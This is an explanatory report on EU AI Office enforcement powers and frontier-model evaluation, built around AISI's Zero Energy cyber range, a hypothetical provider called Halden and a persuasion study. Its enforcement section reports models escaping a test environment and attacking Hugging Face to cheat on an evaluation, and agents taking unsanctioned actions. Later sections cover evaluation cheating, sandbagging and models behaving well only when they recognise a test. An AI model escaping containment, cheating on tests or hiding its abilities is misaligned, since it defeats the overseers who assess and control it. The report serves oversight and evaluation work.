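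Signing the Code does not establish that a company complies with the Act. Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. According to Euronews (2026), most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta has not. A company that has not signed has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". This is probably harder for the Office to check, because its staff have to assess a method that no other company uses.

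### Products from the model's own provider

Before the Omnibus rewrote Article 75, the Office could monitor an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Office now has exclusive competence for such systems, including those from companies in the same group, and for systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, products under EU product-safety laws, and certain systems in law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

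Technical staff have to test the whole product, including its filters and tools. A model might refuse a dangerous request when a tester sends it directly, yet carry it out as part of a chatbot that can search the web and remember earlier conversations. Staff also have to check compliance with the newer transparency rules, for instance whether a generated image carries a machine-readable mark.

Technical staff will have more to do when the rules on high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's remit will then report serious incidents to it, in most cases within 15 days. The procedure for enforcing the rules on AI systems is not yet final. It was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* on 19 November 2026.

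### Questions, tests and orders

According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", its term for informal conversations with a provider. An official who cannot follow the provider's engineers will learn little from these conversations.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the formal powers escalate. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel has raised an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. Article 93 covers corrective measures, from extra safeguards to withdrawing the model from the market. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

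A provider can also be fined for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Before August 2026 the Office depended on providers' consent, and the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline, and may set a minimum connection speed. Access can include the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees.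 The Commission may also hire independent experts to run an evaluation, after checking their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and prepare its next model for them. Without the provider's logs, the Office's staff must keep a complete record of their own in case the two sides later disagree about what the model did.

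In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. Specialists may then have a few days to make an assessment that would normally take months.

### One case from report to order

Halden, a hypothetical provider, states in its Model Report that its new model cannot break into a company's network unaided, because the model failed all ten attempts in a simulation. A specialist at the AI Office reads the five sample transcripts and finds that the model refused to start in three of them.

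The specialist wants to see the other runs. A lawyer has to identify the duty Halden may have breached, in this case state-of-the-art evaluation, and write a request under Article 91 with a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. In the first draft, the lawyer asks Halden to "describe its cyber evaluations in detail". Halden could answer with twenty accurate pages that reveal nothing new. The specialist replaces this with a request for all ten transcripts, the time and tools the model had, and any results from a version trained not to refuse. The precise wording also makes it much easier for the lawyer to prove that the answer was incomplete if Halden leaves something out.

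The transcripts show six refusals, so the model made only four attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all four 41% of the time. Halden adds that it never tested a version without refusals because no customer will use one. This overlooks attackers, who often find ways around refusals, and thieves, who could copy the weights and train the refusals away. The specialist explains this to the lawyer, who turns it into a legal reason why documents are not enough and the Office has to evaluate the model itself.

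The specialist and the lawyer now have to agree on the terms of access. The specialist wants 200 runs in two weeks, with up to 50 million tokens each, or up to about 8,300 tokens per second. If the decision doesn't specify this rate, Halden could technically comply with a connection too slow to finish the test. The specialist would also like the weights. The lawyer objects because the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would be enough, even if it stays on Halden's computers. Asking for the weights would also give Halden grounds for a challenge, and the Office would have to keep them secure.

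The model breaks into the network in 38 of the 200 runs. This result alone does not prove an infringement that the Commission can punish, because Article 101 covers only intentional or negligent conduct. The specialist also has to show that a competent provider would have discovered the problem with methods available when Halden ran its tests. An engineer can easily overlook this requirement, so the lawyer should raise it before the evaluation starts.

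Before ordering measures, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments it offers legally binding. Halden offers a filter that stops 98% of attempts to use the model for hacking. The lawyer is inclined to accept. The specialist points out that an attacker who tries 1,000 times would still get through about 20 times, and wants Halden to suspend accounts that keep trying. Halden refuses, so the Commission orders both measures under Article 93. The specialist writes the test that will show whether Halden has complied, and the lawyer makes sure the order is clear enough to enforce.

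If the Commission also wants to impose a fine, it has to send Halden its preliminary findings. Halden gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file, apart from internal documents, and they will look for any mistake in the 200 runs. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose the fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. By then the specialist who ran the tests may well have left, so a successor has to be able to understand the records.

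### Enforcement since August 2026

The first real cases came from incidents that occurred before the Office had its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. That summer Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models during tests. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported for Reuters that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

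The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies would stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Security engineers, model testers and data specialists would each have to read part of the replies.

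OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The European Commission records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October on loss-of-control incidents and how well people can still monitor new models. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

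On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can use its powers to gather information without opening the proceedings that may lead to a fine. Press reports in October had already called this information-gathering an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word.

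The companies may have a serious defence in Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the Office's authority. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits these cases badly. It concerns planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company planned for its models to attack real organisations.

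Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin during training, so the Act clearly applies to some of the period before release. However, a court could decide that "development" refers only to further work on models already on the market.

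The Commission's argument therefore seems fairly strong if the model in the test was already on sale, and much weaker if nobody outside the company could use it yet. Lawyers cannot tell which was the case from the product's name, because a company may test the weights it sells, a copy with its refusals removed, or a successor trained for several more months. Specialists would have to compare the weights and training records to find out which of these escaped.

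## How a frontier model is evaluated and what skills each step takes

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It starts with a concern about a particular harm and ends with a finding that an official can act on. Very few people are good at all the steps in between, which are designing tasks, writing software, getting the model to perform at its best, preventing it from doing damage, reading what it did, and judging how much can be concluded from the results.

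A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 included every step. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had three OpenAI models try to take it over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts and medians below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

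| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

### Stating the harm

Evaluators begin with a threat model, a short description of who attacks, with what help, against what target, and what counts as success. Without one, they can't test whether a model "is dangerous at hacking," because hacking includes different kinds of attack. A model could be good at tricking an employee into giving up a password but useless at finding an unknown flaw in a server, or the reverse.

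In Zero Energy, the model worked alone to attack a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. To succeed, it had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. It proved this by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A program can check that result without anyone having to judge how well the model did.

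The threat model should also match the decision that the result will inform. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top tier, if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second criterion, because one small simulated network cannot represent many real ones.

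This step takes someone who knows how real attacks happen and someone who knows what the official has to decide. For other risks, the attack expert would give way to a different specialist, such as a biologist or a psychologist.

### Designing tasks that stand for the harm

Short tasks are easy to run and score. AISI has a suite of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks, puzzles in which the model breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. The suite has four levels of difficulty, and AISI built the advanced tasks with two security firms. But such tasks quickly become too easy for new models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner level, so that level could no longer distinguish it from a better model.

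Short tasks can also hide large differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate on short tasks simulating network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who saw only those scores would have expected the two models to do about equally well on Zero Energy.

Small differences in per-step reliability multiply over a long attack, which is probably part of the explanation. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish only about 14%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why evaluators have to test whole attacks to find out how often a model can complete them.

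AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. In its earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for the model to find. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Planting a route guarantees that the task is possible, but the test then measures only whether a model can find what the designers already thought of.

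AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had no planted attack route, which made success more impressive but failure hard to interpret, since nobody knew in advance whether the network could be beaten. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known whether the model was too weak or the network was impenetrable. The Astra models' successes showed that the network could be beaten.

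The range took five months to design, build and secure, and some models solved it the first time AISI used it. Task designers therefore need practical experience of attacking and defending networks, and they need to start on the next test before models beat the current one.

### Building the test software

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to take actions such as attacking a network. In an evaluation, a test program gives the model a task, runs the model's commands on a separate computer, and sends back the output, repeating this until the model finishes or uses up its budget. The program also records everything and scores the result.

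AISI's framework for this is Inspect, which it released as open source in April 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a way of attempting them and a way of scoring the attempts, and Inspect handles the rest. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook, which includes more of the software behind its evaluations. A new office can therefore get much of the basic code free, though it still needs engineers who can adapt it and notice when it goes wrong.

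Tests of AI agents often go wrong. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by researchers at AISI, warns that these tests depend on many pieces of software, any of which can have bugs. If a tool on the test computer crashes, for example, the run will be scored as a failure by the model. In Zero Energy, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI left it out of the count, which seems right, but counting it as a failure would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 92%. Evaluators should write down the rule for discarding runs before they see any results, or they will be tempted to discard runs with results they don't like.

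Scoring is much harder when the answer is an essay or a laboratory plan. Evaluators often use a second model to grade these answers. Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the grading model flags all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 20 dangerous answers and 49 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check a sample of the grades by hand.

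### Getting the model's best performance

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance. A tester who tries only one prompt is likely to underestimate the risk, since a real attacker may work for weeks.

The most obvious obstacle to measuring what a model can do is that it may refuse the task, so AISI tested all three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. The testers then choose the scaffold, the software that lets a model make plans, keep notes and use tools. A poor scaffold might lose the model's notes halfway through a long attack, which would make the model appear less capable than it is.

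The time allowed for each run matters just as much. The median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more than half of those successes as failures. AISI had earlier run frontier models with large computing budgets on tests in software engineering, mathematics, healthcare and cybersecurity, and found that raising such limits changed how capable the models appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

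According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Testers can also help too much. If an expert keeps telling the model which server to look at next, the score partly reflects the expert's skill. AISI gave the agents only their objective, so it can attribute the whole attack to the models. AISI did not measure how much the same models could help a human attacker, which is a separate and equally important question.

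Testers can't know for certain when to stop trying to improve a model's score. A sensible tester tries prompts and tools on practice tasks, keeps the real test separate, and raises the budget until the score stops rising. People learn this skill mostly by working with models every day. It probably also goes out of date faster than the other skills, since a prompt that helped last year's model may hinder this year's.

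### Keeping the test contained

The better a model is at breaking into networks, the more carefully testers have to contain it. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the problem within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had taken unsanctioned action in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which covered several models.

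AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it published on 1 October 2026, sets out three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how the tests and their environments are designed. By then AISI could resume most of its evaluations, though some of the security work remained.

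Removing internet access may cause a test to understate what a model could do outside the test, because the agent cannot look up a manual or download a tool. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. The Astra models succeeded in the Zero Energy tests even though internet access was off throughout. If they had failed, the missing access would have been another possible explanation.

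Zero Energy also had a setup error. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in through the outer ones. The mistake harmed nobody, but it made the result harder to interpret. Both episodes show why an evaluation team needs engineers who specialise in networks and cloud security. The models in this test were looking for such faults in the target, and an agent that can find them there may also find them in the barrier around it.

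### Reading what the agent did

A transcript records everything an agent wrote, the commands it ran and what came back. The score shows only whether the agent succeeded. AISI's most striking observation about Zero Energy was that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI could only have learned this by looking closely at how the models worked.

Transcripts also show when a score is wrong. For example, a model might pass a task by finding an answer file that someone forgot to delete. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The US centre, CAISI, has the same problem, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to find cheating and other measurement faults. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while bugs in the test software usually make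 it look less capable, so the two errors can partly cancel out and produce a plausible but wrong score.

Runs are difficult to read in full because they are so long. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. Models process much of the same text repeatedly, but even if only a tenth of those tokens were new, they would amount to about 5.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about nine weeks to read them.

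In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking matters because a summary of a long attack can sound convincing and still be wrong about why the attack worked.

Evaluators also need to estimate how many cases their search missed. Suppose a search flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts as possible cheating. A researcher then reads 100 of the other 970, chosen at random, and finds two more cases. At that rate, there are about 19 cases among the 970 unflagged transcripts. This check takes from an afternoon to a month, depending on the length of the transcripts, and is easy to skip when a deadline is close.

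People who read transcripts need to know the subject well enough to notice when a step worked but should not have. In a cyber test, for example, they need to recognize that a machine with no password should not have been able to reach an internal server, and ask why it could.

### Working out how sure to be

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 40 runs. Its success rate in the test is 20%, but another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval. A common choice for success rates is the Wilson interval,

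(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. If evaluators used this method in many different tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Evaluators need four times as many runs to halve the uncertainty. With 32 successes in 160 runs, the rate is still 20%, but the interval narrows to about 15% to 27%. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are already good enough.

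If a model fails in all 60 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, because a model with a 5% chance per run would fail all 60 times about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of runs gives roughly this limit. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are good evidence that its true success rate, under the same conditions, is at least about 78%.

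Small samples also make it hard to compare models. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed an industrial range that no earlier model had passed, which is much better evidence that it had improved.

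The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Two offices could therefore correctly report 20% and 89% for the same model.

The harm determines whether an official needs the model's success rate on a single attempt or its higher rate of succeeding at least once in several attempts. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked and can often try again, so the higher rate is closer to the real danger. Someone who asks for a toxin recipe ten times may not know which answer is correct, so the single-attempt rate matters more.

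The 89% figure also holds only if every attempt has the same 20% chance of success. Suppose the test has ten tasks, and the model always solves two and never solves the other eight. Its average is again 20%, but it would still solve only two tasks after a hundred attempts at each. An evaluator therefore has to look at the results for each task before predicting what more attempts would achieve.

Averages across models can mislead in the same way. In the July incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. By Anthropic's count, Claude Mythos 5 alone did so in nine of 43, or 21%. An official with only the pooled figure would underestimate how often Mythos 5 did this.

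This work requires statistical training but not advanced mathematics. Someone with that training has to take part before the test begins, because nobody can add runs to an evaluation after the company has withdrawn access.

### Writing a finding that an official can use

An evaluation team can do its work well and still mislead the people it works for. For example, headlines reported the figures for the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

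A usable finding on Zero Energy would give the test conditions along with the result. Evaluators might report that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a small, well-protected company network in all 12 attempts, without human help and typically for less than $200. They would add that the model had its cyber safeguards off and a head start inside the network, that nobody was defending the network, and that the test did not cover the public version.

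A success proves that the model has the ability, at least in the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, and AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is too weak to pose much risk, and it does not try to, since it rates both Astra models as Critical. The regulator should therefore turn to the safeguards and the security of the weights, because preventing harm now depends mostly on them.

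OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards. AISI's result does not show how well those safeguards work, so it does not establish that any customer could use the public model to break into a company. Nor does it show that the model could escape notice, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to spot the attack and respond. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52% of short tasks on evading detection, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a watchful security team might have made a large difference.

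The setup error limits the conclusion further. The models had no login credentials, but their position resembled that of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the result doesn't show whether they would have got through the outer defences. The danger is still realistic, because criminals often get a foothold by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

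Assessing some of the other limitations takes a specialist. AISI had to turn off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the updates released since September 2026. The network also had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. Officials can list these differences without help, but they need someone who has run such a network to judge whether the attack would have failed on a real one.

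Irregular reported in September that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with AISI's result from the same model, but the two evaluators may have defined "hardened" differently, given the model different amounts of time, or started it from different positions. A regulator should ask both for their settings before deciding that one of them was wrong.

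Common standards would make such disagreements easier to settle. In July 2026 an international network of public evaluation bodies completed its first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members include the EU, the UK and the US.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness does little to weaken the Astra findings, because a model that recognises a simulated network and takes it over anyway has still shown that it can. But it makes failures harder to interpret, since a model might hold back its abilities during a test (known as sandbagging). There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol did so.

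A model's ability to recognise tests does the most damage when evaluators are measuring what the model tends to do. Suppose evaluators watch a model in 200 simulated office tasks, looking for attempts to deceive its user, and find none. At 95% confidence, the true rate should be below about 1.5%. Now suppose the model recognised the test in 180 of the tasks and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 20 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they are consistent with a deception rate of up to about 14% in that situation. The evaluators usually don't know which 20 those were. If the model recognises every test, more runs will not improve the estimate.

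More realistic tests help somewhat, but realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its own research platform and taken steps to conceal where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluators can also look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Such signs are useful evidence, but their absence proves little because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its answer.

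For these reasons AISI recruits people who can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. While a model processes text, it produces millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model reads passages that are clearly tests and passages that clearly aren't, then train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe responds strongly during an evaluation, the model may be treating it as a test, even if its output doesn't mention this. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers try to work out what each pattern represents.

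These methods can mislead too. If all the test passages in the training examples were neatly formatted and the others were messy, the probe may have learned to detect neat formatting. A researcher has to check it on new examples where some test passages are messy and some of the others are neat. A probe that works on one model may not work on its successor, so researchers have to repeat much of this work for each release.

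They also need deeper access than an ordinary API offers. Evaluators must either have the weights or have a company that will run the analysis for them. In the invented Halden case, a version of the model that does not refuse requests was enough to find out whether it could break into a network. If the question had been whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the specialist would have had a much stronger reason to ask for access to its internals.

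### Research scientists and research engineers

AISI's Model Transparency team works on this problem. Its 2026 vacancy notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, divides the work between two roles. Research scientists follow the literature, design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. Research engineers build the systems that make the experiments possible and fast.

In an evaluation like Zero Energy, a scientist would decide what evidence would show that a model was holding back, and an engineer would build a system that could run the experiment hundreds of times and keep the records. According to the notice, scientists should have done hands-on research with language models and be able to write research code. Engineers should be able to write production-quality code, which other people can rely on and maintain, and should have worked with language models at scale. Experience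 with models of more than 100 billion parameters is welcome but not essential. Studying the internal workings of a model that size is partly an engineering problem, because the model can be too large for the memory of a single chip.

The scientist and engineer roles overlap, and AISI invites applications from people anywhere between them, asking which role they lean towards. This overlap is useful because a scientist who cannot read the test software may mistake a bug for a discovery, and an engineer who does not understand the experiment may speed it up in a way that invalidates the results. People in both roles must also be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

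The notice requires applicants to have a record of good work that others can inspect, but not a degree. Blog posts count as well as academic papers. Scientists must also be able to spot flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". The team may review companies' risk assessments before a model's release.

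## Specialists other than machine-learning engineers

AISI's Model Transparency team recruits people who study models professionally. The AI Office needs such people too, but its July 2026 call for technology specialists covers a much wider range of work. The ten sub-profiles that the European Commission describes in the call fall into nine groups.

| Group | Sub-profile | Examples of the expertise wanted |
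|---|---|---|
| Model science | AI and machine learning; AI safety | Training large models, interpretability, red-teaming |
| Software | AI software engineering | Complex AI systems, software frameworks |
| Security | AI security | Protecting weights, assessing AI-enabled attacks |
| Risk areas | AI risk areas | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights |
| Social science | AI sociotechnical work | Experiments and surveys on risks to society |
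| Audit | AI audit and compliance | Checking models and systems against legal requirements |
| Infrastructure | AI infrastructure | Chips, data centres, hardware supply chains |
| Forecasting | Strategic foresight and quantitative analysis | Capability trends, economics, game theory |
| Project management | Technical project management | Coordinating specialists from different fields |

A machine-learning engineer could usually do the work in model science and software, and some of the security work. The rest takes different training.

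The Commission's first call, in March 2024, had no such list. It sought research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, hardware specialists and other technical staff, according to the University of Groningen's reprint of the announcement, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024). Artificialintelligenceact.eu reported at the time that applicants needed at least a year in a technical job and a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant field. A chemist might have qualified, but a psychologist who ran experiments on voters would have had difficulty qualifying as technical staff. That December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) advertised for "social science profiles", by which it meant lawyers and policy officers.

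The most likely reason for the change is that the work is different. In 2024, new staff were to help write codes of practice and develop ways to test models. Since August 2026, staff have had to establish facts about particular companies, and many of those facts are more about a building, a procedure or the public's reactions than about the model itself.

The 2024 call already mentioned hardware, cybersecurity, bias and misinformation, though, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. Applicants in 2026 can match a single sub-profile or bring a mix of skills. The Commission expects only about 40 openings in 2027, which also have to cover lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so many of the specialists will have to work in more than one field.

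### Judging whether an answer would help an attacker

A machine-learning engineer can measure how often a model answers questions about a dangerous pathogen and whether its answers match an answer key. A biologist is much better placed to judge whether those answers would help someone trying to cause harm.

As an invented example, suppose an attack has five stages. A novice has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 5% chance at the last, so the whole attempt succeeds about 3.3% of the time. If a model makes one of the easy stages certain, the figure rises to 3.6%. If it raises the chance at the hard stage to 50%, the figure rises to about 33%. The model may have given an equally accurate answer in both cases, and a test that only measures accuracy would give both the same score. Experts are the right people to judge which stage is the hard one, though they will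 disagree.

Biologists and chemists also know what written instructions tend to leave out, such as what an experiment looks like when it starts to go wrong. An engineer may be alarmed by a model's answer that would be useless in a laboratory, and may overlook a dull answer about equipment that would help someone do the work.

The Commission wants risk-area specialists who also understand AI. A chemist who has never worked with models might try one prompt, get a refusal and conclude that the model is harmless. One person cannot cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, since a virologist is not much better than an engineer at judging advice about radioactive material.

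### Weights, chips and company procedures

Security engineers look at how a provider protects its model weights. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, and the provider limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them to one megabit per second. A thief would need about 93 days to copy them over the network, which gives the provider a good chance of noticing. At 100 megabits per second, the theft would take about 22 hours. An engineer would check the limit and look for ways around it, such as a backup system, a contractor's account or a disk someone could carry out of the building.

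The same sub-profile covers a rather different job, assessing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. An expert at breaking into networks may know little about confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, even from the people who run the machine.

Hardware specialists can check a provider's claims about how much computation it used to train a model. Estimating this from the number of chips requires the chips' peak speed, which can vary with the number format. Many chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so using the wrong speed could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to misclassify a model under the AI Act's compute threshold.

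Electricity bills provide another check on what a provider reports. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, then 10,000 chips running for 35 days use about 11.8 gigawatt-hours. If the bills show 20 gigawatt-hours, the run may have been longer than the provider reported, or another project may have been using the same building. An engineer who has trained large models will know some of this, but probably not how to read a data centre's power records.

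An auditor tests whether a company follows its own procedures. Suppose a company promises that two people approve every change to a safety filter. The auditor picks 60 changes at random from the software's history, rather than from a list the company prepared, and asks for the dated approvals. If all 60 were properly approved, the company probably breaks the rule less than 5% of the time. The auditor also checks whether anyone wrote the approvals after the changes went live.

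The European Commission's report on the Code of Practice includes a detailed checklist for who holds which responsibility for risk. The Code also requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture, which is harder to audit because an organisation chart doesn't show it. An auditor might look for a launch that someone delayed over a safety concern and find out what happened to that person afterwards.

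*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes between how auditable a provider is and how much capacity exists to check it independently. It warns that more documentation from a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification. An auditor who reads only what the provider chose to write down adds little. A provider can also follow a bad procedure perfectly, so a model scientist still has to judge whether the procedure would catch any problems.

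Forecasters and project managers have less obvious roles. A good forecaster might have warned AISI that Zero Energy would not last long. A project manager makes sure that the chemist, the engineer and the lawyer finish their parts before the office's access to the provider's model ends or a legal deadline passes.

### An experiment on persuasion

Evaluators who study harmful manipulation have to measure how people react, which is a social scientist's job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 members of the public. Five of the eight researchers work at AISI, which also funded the study.

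In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, using three questions scored from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text chat with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. After the chat, participants answered the same three questions again.

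The researchers measured how much more opinions changed than in the control group, because people may change their answers simply from taking part.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
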